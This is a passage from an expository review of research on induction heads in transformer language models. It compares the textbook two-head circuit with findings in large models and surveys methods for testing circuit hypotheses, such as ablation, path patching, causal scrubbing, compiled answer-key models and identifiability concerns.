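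Rare tokens may have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the smallest model, some HTML fragments and symbols from non-Latin scripts became more alike after instruction tuning. Lazić and colleagues suspect that the instruction data contained few of these tokens, but could not check.

A one-layer model can also fail to copy unseen words even though its architecture allows it. In *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025), only models with all their weight matrices rewritten in a special form generalised to unseen output words. Training just one of these matrices from scratch removed this ability, and in unmodified models the error on unseen words kept growing during training.

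### A bias visible in the weights

Models sometimes depart from the copying rule even when no new tokens or memorised pairs are involved. In an informal experiment, a researcher trained small attention-only models on 24-letter sequences, each made of one random six-letter block repeated four times. One model had two layers, and another had a single layer in which each key also included information from the previous position.

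The direct path runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding without passing through any attention head. In both models, this path lowered the logit of the current letter. This usually helps because, after the first block, the next letter is almost always one of the others in the block and matches the current letter only once in 26 times.

The weights therefore suggested an input on which the models should do badly: blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC. Such blocks are possible in training but very rare. The average loss rose as expected:

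| Model | Ordinary sequences | Sequences with doubled letters |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, with keys that include the previous position | 1.24 | 2.31 |
| Two layers | 1.40 | 2.31 |

Suppression of the current letter probably explains only part of the increase in loss. In repetitions of AABBCC, A is followed by A half the time and by B half the time, so a textbook circuit that matches one letter cannot predict which comes next. That uncertainty alone would add about 0.5 to the average loss, roughly half of the increase in each model. A circuit that matched the last two letters would not have this uncertainty.

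The two models had similar losses on ordinary sequences but differed on inputs outside their training data. The researcher gave them one six-letter block followed by a different one, as in XYZRSTABCDEF, and measured the loss for continuing with each block. The two-layer model's loss was much lower for the first block (0.73) than for the second (6.42). The one-layer model's loss was slightly lower for the second block (0.73) than for the first (0.99).

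## What do induction heads in full language models match and copy?

In a two-layer model, researchers can follow induction through the weights. This is much harder in a language model with dozens of layers and MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour. They give the model a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and look for heads with two properties:

- *Prefix matching.* The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
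- *Copying.* The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Testing heads on random tokens rules out simpler explanations, such as a head that attends to any earlier word that would fit the sentence. Heads show both properties to varying degrees, so the number of induction heads in a model depends on the chosen threshold.

This definition let Olsson and colleagues look for induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters, but finding the heads does not show how much they contribute. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium but only correlational in large models. They ran more than 50,000 ablations, but none on the full-scale models. They also noted that larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which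 might form at the same time and account for part of the improvement.

### What the definition leaves open

A head can meet this definition without using the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described. *some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, separates the behavioural definition from that mechanism. A head with the right attention and output might rely on one previous-token head, a longer chain of heads or pointer arithmetic. According to the post, many people wrongly believe researchers have already worked out the mechanism in large models.

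A head's behaviour on random tokens may also be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary text. In GPT-2, heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 (the first number is the layer) all rank in the top 10 per cent for both prefix matching and copying. But when GPT-2 has to name the person who received something, heads 9.6 and 9.9 copy the name to the output, while heads 5.5 and 6.9 influence 9.6 and 9.9 through other heads. The author suspects that some heads do more complicated work on ordinary text and default to induction when random tokens provide nothing else to use. The definition can also miss relevant heads. The author and colleagues found heads in the smallest GPT-2 that depended heavily on distant context but had low induction scores.

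Heads in larger models also seem to do several things at once. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations while the model read passages from four novels. The operations included attending to the previous token and to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. The median head gave only 23 per cent of its attention to its most common operation, excluding attention to the start token and other positions that collect idle attention.

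Some researchers now identify induction heads by prefix matching alone and drop copying from the definition. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way. They argue that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so copying scores separate induction heads from the rest less clearly. They gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to recognise strings with a pattern, such as XHXH. Removing one induction head made little difference, but removing three or more cut recall on strings with a pattern by 75 to 77 per cent. The model also began to produce broken outputs, so general damage may explain part of the drop.

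### Copying words instead of tokens

One of the heads Olsson and colleagues found in their 13-billion-parameter model could help with translation. When the model read the same text in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in an earlier language whose meaning came next. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens but only 0.20 for copying, whereas a head that copied literally scored 0.89 for copying. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process the translation head's output further.

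Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, propose that language models have two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads copy the exact next token, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name, even if it consists of several tokens. To find concept heads, they test whether a head passes on information about more than the next token. Take "waxwing", which a model may read as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing":

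1. The original prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing". It then repeats the random tokens and ends with "w".
2. A second prompt has the same ending, but different random tokens replace everything before the repetition, so there is nothing to copy.
3. The researchers record one head's output at the last random token of the original prompt, just before "w", and insert it at the same place in the second prompt.
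4. They measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

A head that copied only the next token would promote "w", which the prompt already contains. If the head raises the probability of "ax", it has probably passed on information about the whole word. To find token heads, Feucht and colleagues replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one. They also checked whether concept heads just copy several tokens at a time. Some heads raised the probability of the second random token, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names.

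They applied this method to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and found little overlap between the strongest token heads and the strongest concept heads. If the text contains "the windowpane" and "the" later appears again, token heads attend to "window", the token that came next, while concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning. A few heads do both to some extent.

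To test what the heads do, Feucht and colleagues gave each model a list of ten words followed by a second list, such as the English translations, and had it supply a word in the second list. They replaced the outputs of the strongest heads of one kind with their averages over random documents. In Llama-2-7B, the two kinds of ablation had different effects:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
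|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |

A model can still copy English words after losing either its token heads or its concept heads, because it can copy a familiar word through the word's tokens or its meaning. In all four models, removing concept heads damaged tasks that depend on meaning much more than it damaged literal copying. The results of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia. The separation between the two kinds of head was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help with meaning too.

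Llama-2-7B with 32 token heads removed could still repeat the meaning of a sentence but changed the wording, for example from "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a single line meant to do the same thing. Both models had evidently kept information about the content after losing some of the exact tokens.

Feucht and colleagues also moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from one translation prompt to another. The first prompt asked the model to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the second asked it to translate a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. The model then answered the second prompt with the Chinese word for "child". When they instead moved the outputs of function vector heads, which carry information about the task, the output language changed but the word's meaning stayed the same.

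Concept heads differ from the textbook circuit mainly in what they copy. The textbook OV circuit passes a token's identity directly to the logits, while a concept head copies a meaning that earlier layers have assembled from several tokens. Later layers still have to express that meaning in the right language. A concept head may still find what to copy by matching identical tokens. In an example on the project page, Feucht and colleagues number the words in a list and in its translation, so the "10" before a missing translation can match the "10" before the original word.

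However, a concept head can attend to the end of a word only if the key there records what came before the whole word. A builder could add a previous-word head to provide this key and reserve a block of the residual stream for meanings. The extended circuit would explain how meanings move between positions, but not how the model forms them and turns them back into tokens, which is most of the computation.

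### Matching more than one token

The textbook induction head matches a single token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that in the smallest GPT-2, head 5.5 mostly does this, while head 5.1 needs a longer match. Head 5.5 adds about the same amount to the correct token's logit however many preceding tokens match, but head 5.1's contribution rises sharply once the match is long. The same difference appeared on text from GPT-2's training distribution. Head 5.5 mostly responded to single-token matches, whereas there was usually a long match when head 5.1 attended to anything besides the start token.

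To measure the effect of longer matches across Mistral-7B, Oskin compared the attention that a position received with the head's average for that distance. Positions received 1.7 times the average after a single-token match, 3.8 times after a two-token match, and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. Of the 107 heads that attended strongly to positions after single-token matches, 101 attended clearly more strongly to positions after longer ones.

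In a hand-built circuit that adds match scores for several preceding tokens, each additional match multiplies a position's weight by a constant before softmax normalises it, as in the small Markov-chain models. Oskin interprets the Mistral results as the same exponential rule. But average attention more than doubled when a second token matched, then rose by only about a fifth when three or more matched. The effect may level off, or softmax may limit it, since a head that already puts most of its attention on a match can't increase it much further. In either case, longer matches change only the matching step, and a modest extension of the textbook circuit can account for them.

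### Choosing among several matches

Heads can also differ in which of several matches they attend to most. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and examined the induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first, while head 4 spread its attention about equally over all of them. Head 7 behaved much like head 4 but also attended to nearby tokens.

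The hand-built circuit can reproduce preferences for early or late matches with a small score that depends on position. To see whether heads also use context, Saanum and Schulz scrambled the tokens in the third repetition, so that it no longer helped predict the others. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. They also made three scrambled versions of the phrase and repeated each one three times in a random order. At first, head 7 attended to successors in all the versions, but later mostly to those in earlier copies of the current version.

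Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head learns from the context, perhaps with the help of an error signal. But a circuit with fixed weights could behave similarly by matching several preceding tokens. In a scrambled phrase, the current token still occurs, but the tokens before it usually differ, so the position after it gets a lower score. When a version first appears, the circuit finds only partial matches. Once that version has appeared before, the longer match scores higher. The experiment used one phrase and five heads from one model, so it cannot show how common such heads are.

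*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* studies the same behaviour more systematically. In its simpler task, the researchers put eight random tokens into four different orders, called chunks, and repeated each chunk eight times in a shuffled sequence. Every chunk contains the same tokens, so the current token alone usually does not determine the next one, and a head has to use earlier copies of the same chunk to predict it.

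A match of two or three tokens would usually be enough here. Two neighbouring tokens in one chunk have about a 33 per cent chance of also occurring side by side, in the same order, in at least one of the other three chunks. For three tokens in a row, the chance is about 5 per cent. In the harder task, chunks of four tokens form larger chunks, which determine the order of the small ones. To predict the next small chunk at the end of the current one, a model has to use information from at least four tokens back.

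The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Some induction heads in later layers came to follow the right chunks as the sequence went on, while those in earlier layers did not. Some of the findings also held in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. Unlike the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, the largest still did better than chance without its induction heads, so either it had another way to predict these sequences or the method for identifying induction heads missed a few.

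To find out how the later heads distinguish the chunks, the researchers looked for heads whose outputs showed whether the current chunk was the same as the one before. They call these context matching heads. One of them, head 13.4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, always attends to the previous token.

When the researchers removed head 13.4, head 14.3 in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right chunk. In the textbook circuit, which has only one previous-token head, removing that head would stop the induction head from finding successors. Other previous-token heads could explain why head 14.3 still found them. The researchers suggest that a chain of previous-token heads can pass information forward one position at a time, so head 13.4 may supply information from further back. This changes the choice among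 matches, but the chain extends the first step of the textbook circuit without changing the principle.

### Choices that longer matches do not explain

A longer match does not always identify the right occurrence. The same paper gives Qwen2.5-1.5B a text whose writer visited San Antonio and San Francisco and saw the Alamo in San Antonio. The text ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". The word before the final "San" is "liked", but the words before the earlier ones are "visited" and "and". Neither earlier "San" gives a longer match, so the model has to connect the Alamo with San Antonio, using the prompt or knowledge from training.

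Head 19.3, which had followed the right chunks in the artificial sequences, attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". Head 2.3, which had not, attended about equally to both. The researchers found similar preferences with 16 texts of this kind, each in two versions with the examples in opposite orders. They measured attention, not how much these heads affected the model's answers.

Induction heads can also match categories of words. Olsson and colleagues made up two-word lines that each followed one of four templates, and gave each template a numerical label. For "January bird", one induction head in their largest model mostly attended to the label of "April fish", which followed the same template, rather than that of "grey bird", which shared a word. On similar problems, it gave about 65 per cent of its attention to the correct labels. A hand-built circuit could do this if its token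 vectors represented the categories and its first layer stored both words, but the builder would have to assign words to categories, which the trained model learns to do during training.

Oskin compared such choices with longest-suffix matching, a text-only rule that picks the earlier occurrence preceded by the longest run of tokens that also precedes the current one. The comparison used 16 heads in Mistral-7B that read from an earlier occurrence of the current token. Oskin chose the heads using one half of the novels and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the test.

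For each choice of occurrence, Oskin copied the token that followed it and added this prediction to a simple forecaster based on word counts. The improvement was measured by how often the forecaster agreed with Mistral's own top prediction:

| How the earlier occurrence is chosen | Improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.30–0.49 |
| The latest one | 0.59–0.74 |
| Four text-only rules, including longest-suffix matching | 0.83–0.96 |
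| Attention of the 16 heads | 1.56–1.60 |

The text-only rules therefore recovered a little over half of the improvement. Longest-suffix matching picked the same occurrence as the heads about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads' choice gave the right token and the rule's did not. In nearly 80 per cent of those, the tokens before the two occurrences did not match at all. The heads often picked an occurrence in the same scene or about the same person. For instance, they completed "to pay the" with "coach", copied from "to tell the coach" shortly before.

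However, this 80 per cent comes from cases where the heads disagreed with longest-suffix matching, which are bound to include many occurrences with short matches or none. Oskin did not measure how common such occurrences are among all candidates, so the figure alone does not show that the heads favour them. The forecasting results are better evidence that the heads use something else, because adding the heads improved even the best text-only rule by about 0.9 points. Oskin did not ablate any heads, so it is unclear how much Mistral relies on them.

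These heads choose among matches in a way that is hard to add to the textbook circuit. A builder could give each position a vector summarising its scene and add the similarity of two scenes to the match score. This would barely change the attention formula, but the circuit would not explain how the model produces the summaries that now determine the choice.

Matching by meaning also seems to depend on distance. Oskin hid an item in a long document and asked about it using either its name or a description that shared no important words with it. Both worked about nine times in ten when the item was a thousand tokens back. At 32,000 tokens in Mistral-7B and 128,000 in Llama-3.1-70B, the name still worked about nine times in ten, but the description almost never did. The experiment tested whole models, so the failure could lie outside the induction heads.

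### Position-based routes in real models

GPT-2 is the clearest candidate for a language model that uses pointer arithmetic, and Olsson and colleagues saw signs of it there. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so its heads can copy positions. Pointer arithmetic changes how the model finds the match but not what it copies, and the position-based hand-built circuit accounts for this mechanism.

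Llama, OLMo 2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Mistral use rotary encoding, which keeps positions out of the residual stream. In Mistral-7B, four of the 13 heads that Oskin selected on both halves of the novels attended more to earlier occurrences of the current token than to the tokens that followed those occurrences. This looks like the first step of pointer arithmetic, but attention alone does not show whether the heads copy positions or what later heads do with their output.

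A further experiment is evidence against Mistral using position to retrieve distant text. Oskin hid a seven-digit number in a long document, then changed the stored positions of the keys for text outside the most recent 8,192 tokens. The model still retrieved the number every time, even when all those keys had the same position. It failed only when the keys were given the current token's position or positions too far outside the range used in training.

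With every digit at the same position, the model could not use position to put them in order, so the keys must already have contained information about the order. This fits K-composition, in which each digit's key includes a record of the digit before it. The weights also support this explanation. Of 248 heads that Oskin identified as reading such information from keys, 167 received their strongest input from heads in the first two layers. On average, those early heads gave 49 per cent of their attention to the previous token, compared with 2 per cent for heads in general. Oskin inferred these connections from the weights and did not test them by removing the early heads.

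## How can one test whether a trained model uses the textbook circuit?

The claim that a model uses the textbook circuit covers where its heads attend, what they copy, how they connect and whether anything else contributes. Each common test checks only some of these. The tests below run from weakest to strongest, but a model without the textbook circuit could pass any one of them.

### Scoring attention and copying

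The quickest test is prefix matching on repeated random tokens, which Chen and colleagues used to score heads in Pythia models. A high score shows that a head attends to the right position on such sequences, but not how it finds that position. If the repeated block has 50 tokens, the right position is always 49 places back, so a head that always attends 49 places back gets a perfect score regardless of the tokens. Varying the block length identifies such a head, but it can't distinguish pointer arithmetic from the textbook circuit, because the second head attends to the same position in both.

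A head can also get a high copying score for reasons other than induction. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* gives an example from a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Head 1.5 (layer 1, head 5, counting from 0) attends and copies like an induction head. It also seems to attend to earlier tokens that tend to recur in text, whatever came before them, and raise their logits, which the researchers call parroting. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, parroting helps the model predict his name again. A head can therefore score well on both tests even when part of its effect on ordinary text comes from something other than induction.

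### Removing heads and keeping heads

If removing a head makes induction worse, the model was using that head on those inputs. If removing it has no effect, another head may do the same job, like the weaker induction heads that Singh and colleagues found.

The result also depends on what replaces the head's normal signal. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* tested the smallest GPT-2 on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model continues with another number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 reduced this to 82.5 per cent, but giving the head a different number reduced it only to 88.0 per cent. The head probably helps the model recognise that the token is a number, but not which number it is. Similarly, replacing an induction head's output with its output on another sequence removes information about which token to copy,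 but keeps anything the head adds on every sequence.

The opposite test keeps one head and removes the others of its kind. A pass shows that the head is sufficient, but the others may also contribute. The same paper illustrates the problem with a majority vote among identical voters. With five voters, any three can decide the result, so ten groups of three would pass the sufficiency test even though all five vote. To test whether a group is complete, one can remove it and check whether the remaining voters still give the right answer.

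### Patching a single connection

Path patching tests connections instead of whole heads. Researchers run the model on two inputs and combine the activations so that only chosen routes carry values from the second input. To test K-composition, they can replace the previous-token head's contribution to the induction head's keys with its output on an unrelated sequence, and leave everything else unchanged. If the model stops predicting B, the connection was carrying information that the prediction depended on.

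Average loss can hide such an effect, because decreases on some tokens can offset increases on others. One article in the path-patching study mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction, so damaging the induction heads reduces the loss on that token. Averaging the absolute change in loss on each token avoids this cancellation.

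Patching also misses any information that both inputs share. If the two inputs have different tokens but the same positions, replacing the previous-token head's position information changes nothing. That information then seems unimportant, although the head needs it to find the previous token.

### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

The strongest test in common use keeps only the proposed circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations one can resample (replace with values from another input) without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers resample all of these activations at once and measure how well the model still predicts. If it predicts about as well as before, the proposed connections are sufficient on the data tested.

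*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers used attention patterns to choose head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They tested predictions on web text, but only after tokens where induction generally predicts better than word-pair statistics. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in each case.

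The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when both induction heads received input from an unrelated sequence. The heads' normal input therefore lowers the loss by 0.053, and a hypothesis's score is the share of this reduction that it restores. For example, a score of 35 per cent corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

The researchers' first hypothesis was the textbook circuit, divided into three claims:

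- *Queries* depend only on the embedding of the current token.
- *Keys* depend only on the previous-token head, which always copies from the preceding position.
- *Values* depend only on the embedding of the token that the head copies.

They tested each claim separately, then all three together, and revised the hypothesis five times:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
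| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Include the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Use the last three tokens in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

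*Revision 1* produced the largest gain. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads use these copies as well as the original embedding. The researchers restored this information but took the first-layer attention patterns from the unrelated sequence, so the induction heads could rely only on how the first-layer heads usually attend.

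*Revision 2* allowed the induction heads to match more than one token.

*Revision 3* dealt with three first-layer heads that often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Attending to a copy gives the same output as attending to the token itself, but borrowing an attention pattern from another sequence destroys this behaviour. The researchers ran these three heads and the previous-token head normally. The score rose to 91 per cent, but the hypothesis no longer specified much about what the four heads do.

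*Revision 4* made the hypothesis more specific again. It added the assumption that the three heads behave as if they always attend to the current token, and it restored the earlier treatment of the previous-token head. The score fell by only five points.

*Revision 5* allowed for cases where the previous-token head attends to a token other than the previous one. For example, the apostrophe in "I've" becomes two tokens, and the head attends from "ve" back to "I". The researchers divided positions into typical and atypical, and took attention patterns only from positions of the same type.

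At every stage, the combined score is within 1.5 percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook circuit, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. This is expected if a head needs its queries, keys and values all to be right at once. Moderately good results on the separate tests therefore don't guarantee a good circuit. For example, three scores of 90 per cent would give a combined score of about 73 per cent.

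The 35 per cent score is strong evidence against the textbook graph in this model, but it does not mean that the textbook connections account for only 35 per cent of the heads' effect. Resampling adds wrong information as well as removing the right information, and induction heads that normally read several copies of a token then receive copies that disagree. Revision 1 adds routes but keeps the textbook algorithm, while revision 2 changes the rule for matching. When the Redwood researchers asked some members of Olsson's team to guess the score, their answers were roughly right.

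*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* later repeated the analysis on a model of the same design, using a stricter measure. It averaged the absolute change in loss over all tokens, not just those where induction tends to help. The textbook circuit scored 28.2 per cent. Including the other first-layer heads at the current or previous position raised the score to 48.6 per cent, using the last three tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent, and also including the connections that head 1.5 needs for parroting raised it to 73.5 per cent. Multiplying the separate scores for the textbook circuit would give only about 17 per cent, so the product matched the combined score less closely than in the earlier analysis.

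A high score can mislead too. A hypothesis that includes every connection scores 100 per cent by definition, so a score means little unless one knows how much the hypothesis leaves out. The score also depends on the baseline. If a model is usually right and confident, an unrelated input can raise its loss so much that even a poor hypothesis seems to recover nearly all of the difference.

### Compiled models as an answer key

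Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained model, so researchers can judge a circuit-finding method on such a model only by indirect evidence. In a compiled model, the program determines which connections the network needs, so researchers can check the method's results against them.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards through the network. At each connection, it replaces the normal signal with one from a corrupted input and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

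*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tests ACDC on two Tracr models, one that calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are x and one that reverses a sequence. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs. When it replaced them with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero. A likely reason is that an unused component in a compiled model already outputs zero, so replacing its output with zero changes nothing. A corrupted input, however, may leave a necessary activation, such as position information, unchanged.

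In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) treat the search as an optimisation problem. They give each connection a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its normal signal it keeps, with the rest coming from a corrupted input. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers together, with a penalty for keeping too many connections, and a final step rounds each number to 0 or 1. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits in the same two Tracr models.

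The same method also found smaller circuits in GPT-2 than earlier methods did. Its circuit for naming the recipient in a sentence had 2.65 times fewer connections than the next-best method's circuit and matched the model's predictions equally well. However, GPT-2 has no known correct circuit to compare these with, so a smaller circuit that reproduces the predictions may still be wrong.

Neither answer key was for induction. Of the six tasks that Conmy and colleagues studied, induction was the only one without a complete circuit from earlier work to compare with. One could compile the four-line RASP program for induction and test a method on that, but success would have the same limits as success on the other two programs. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, consider Tracr models unrealistic test cases because their weights are sparse and they lack superposition. Almost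 any connection that has an effect in a Tracr model is necessary, whereas in a trained model many components have small effects, and one has to decide which of them belong to the circuit.

### Training a model to follow a known circuit

*InterpBench* is a collection of 86 models that combine a known circuit with more natural weights. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a program compiled with Tracr. The other follows a simplified version of the circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 names the recipient.

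Gupta and colleagues assign each part of the compiled model to a head or MLP layer in a new transformer. They then run both models on two inputs and replace one part's output on the first input with its output on the second. They train the new model to give the same answer as the compiled model after this swap. This existing technique, called interchange intervention training, never swaps the outputs of components outside the assigned circuit, so these can also affect the answer.

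Models trained this way agreed with the compiled models on every swap in the validation data, yet components outside the circuit often had large effects. Gupta and colleagues therefore also required that swapping the output of an outside component leave the answer unchanged. With this stricter training, the outside components had little effect. Likewise, testing only the heads in a proposed learned circuit cannot show that the other heads are irrelevant.

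The resulting models have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weight distribution is also much closer to an ordinary trained model's. They used 16 of these models to compare circuit-finding methods. ACDC outperformed Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two.

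ACDC's advantage may partly come from how these models were trained. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, which were very small in these models, possibly because the models had learned to pass every swap. Each model performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore see the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on these models is unlikely to work on large language models. They also found that replacing the outputs of components outside the known circuits with zeros had effects. The known circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, although researchers widely regard this method, called zero ablation, as unreliable.

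### Do two networks share an interpretation?

Another approach is to test whether a trained model works the same way as a model with a known algorithm. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Checking every possible model is impossible, so they estimate equivalence from samples.

To compare two networks, they create a variant of each that should have the same interpretation, for instance by changing components outside its circuit. They then measure how closely a linear map can convert one network's internal representations into another's, and ask whether each network is closer to its own variant or to the other network. If the interpretations are equivalent, each answer should be about equally likely. Over n rounds with two comparisons each, let s be the number of times a network is closer to its own variant. The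 score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

It is 1 when a network is closer to its own variant half the time, 0.5 when the network is closer three quarters of the time, and 0 when the network is always closer.

In their main experiment, Sun and Toneva used the strict training method from *InterpBench* to make 600 networks from six programs for recognising permutations, then compared the networks. Congruity was high between networks from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks from different sorting programs, and only 0.01 between those from sorting and counting programs. Congruity therefore distinguished algorithms that accuracy could not, and gave intermediate scores to similar ones.

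They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on naming the recipient in a sentence, a task for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. But they made the variants in this experiment by changing components outside those published circuits, so the result depends on the circuits being right.

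For induction, one could measure the congruity between a trained model and many variants of the textbook circuit. A low score would not necessarily mean that their algorithms differ. A linear map can turn a one-hot position into a single number but not back again, so two models that store positions in these two ways could get a low score even if they follow the same steps. Congruity also cannot identify the algorithm that two models share unless someone already understands one of them.

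### Several circuits can pass the same test

Méloux and colleagues argue that more than one explanation may pass even a strict test. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data can determine a unique value for it. They ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the same sense.

One study examined a small XOR network in two ways. The first was to search for circuits, which turned up 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. The second was to start with two candidate algorithms and search for places in the network that matched them. This turned up 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Swapping values at those places always had the effect expected from the matching algorithm.

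Larger networks had more explanations. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

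The problem also affects comparisons between circuits. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) used a version of Edge Pruning on a GPT-2-style model and found that its circuits for two consecutive predictions in a recall task shared no connections. The researchers concluded that the model mostly uses different mechanisms for the two predictions. This may be right, but if several circuits suffice for each prediction, the method could have picked two that share no connections by chance. Running the method repeatedly on the same prediction would show how much the circuits vary from run to run.

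There are several replies to the objection:

- *Uniqueness may not matter.* If an explanation predicts what a model will do and allows people to change it reliably, it may be good enough for practical purposes. This works for someone who wants to weaken induction in a model, but not for someone who wants to know whether the textbook account is true of it.
- *Prefer the simplest circuit.* Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since one extra component is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. In their experiments, sparsity did not single out one answer.
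- *Use stricter tests.* A test can require an explanation to account for every internal state, or to justify leaving a component out by showing that it has no effect. The extra requirement in *InterpBench* is of this kind.
- *Combine several kinds of evidence.* An explanation that survives tests at different levels, and on different inputs, is more credible than one that scores well on a single measure.
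- *Large models may be different.* Transformers trained on text have far more varied tasks than an XOR network. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale.

They also note that unique explanations may sometimes be unattainable. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions.

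For induction, much of the ambiguity is about which heads the model uses. If any of three similar heads can match and copy, the circuits that use them have different graphs but the same algorithm. K-composition and pointer arithmetic are different algorithms, but one can distinguish them with inputs that repeat the current token many times, because the repeats lower the match scores only in the simple pointer circuit.

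### Worked example: two previous-token heads and three induction heads

A two-layer attention-only model trained on text might have two first-layer heads, P1 and P2, that attend to the previous token, and three second-layer heads, I1, I2 and I3, that score well for prefix matching and copying. The model could still contain the textbook circuit, because some of these heads may be unnecessary for induction.

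There are six possible connections between the two kinds of head and 21 combinations that include at least one of each. This is few enough to test them all, using both repeated random tokens and ordinary text:

| Test | Result that supports the textbook circuit | Result that supports only a looser claim |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each of the 21 combinations in turn | One pair, such as P1 and I1, does as well as all five heads | Several pairs do equally well, or only larger groups succeed |
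| Remove the successful pair | Induction disappears | The other heads still perform induction |
| Resample every input to I1 that the textbook circuit leaves out | The loss on each token hardly changes | Queries, keys and values pass separately but not together |
| Change the token before the earlier A | I1's attention to B stays the same | Its attention falls, so it uses longer matches |
| Let A occur several times with different successors | I1 attends equally to each successor | It prefers recent successors or those in a similar context |
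| Replace P1 and I1 with exact matching and copying | Predictions stay the same for all tokens | Predictions change, or stay the same only for common tokens |

One can train a second model, with the same size and spare heads, to follow the textbook circuit, and run the same tests on it. Its scores would show what to expect when the hypothesis is true. If it scores 97 per cent on the joint resampling test and the original model scores 75 per cent, the test alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

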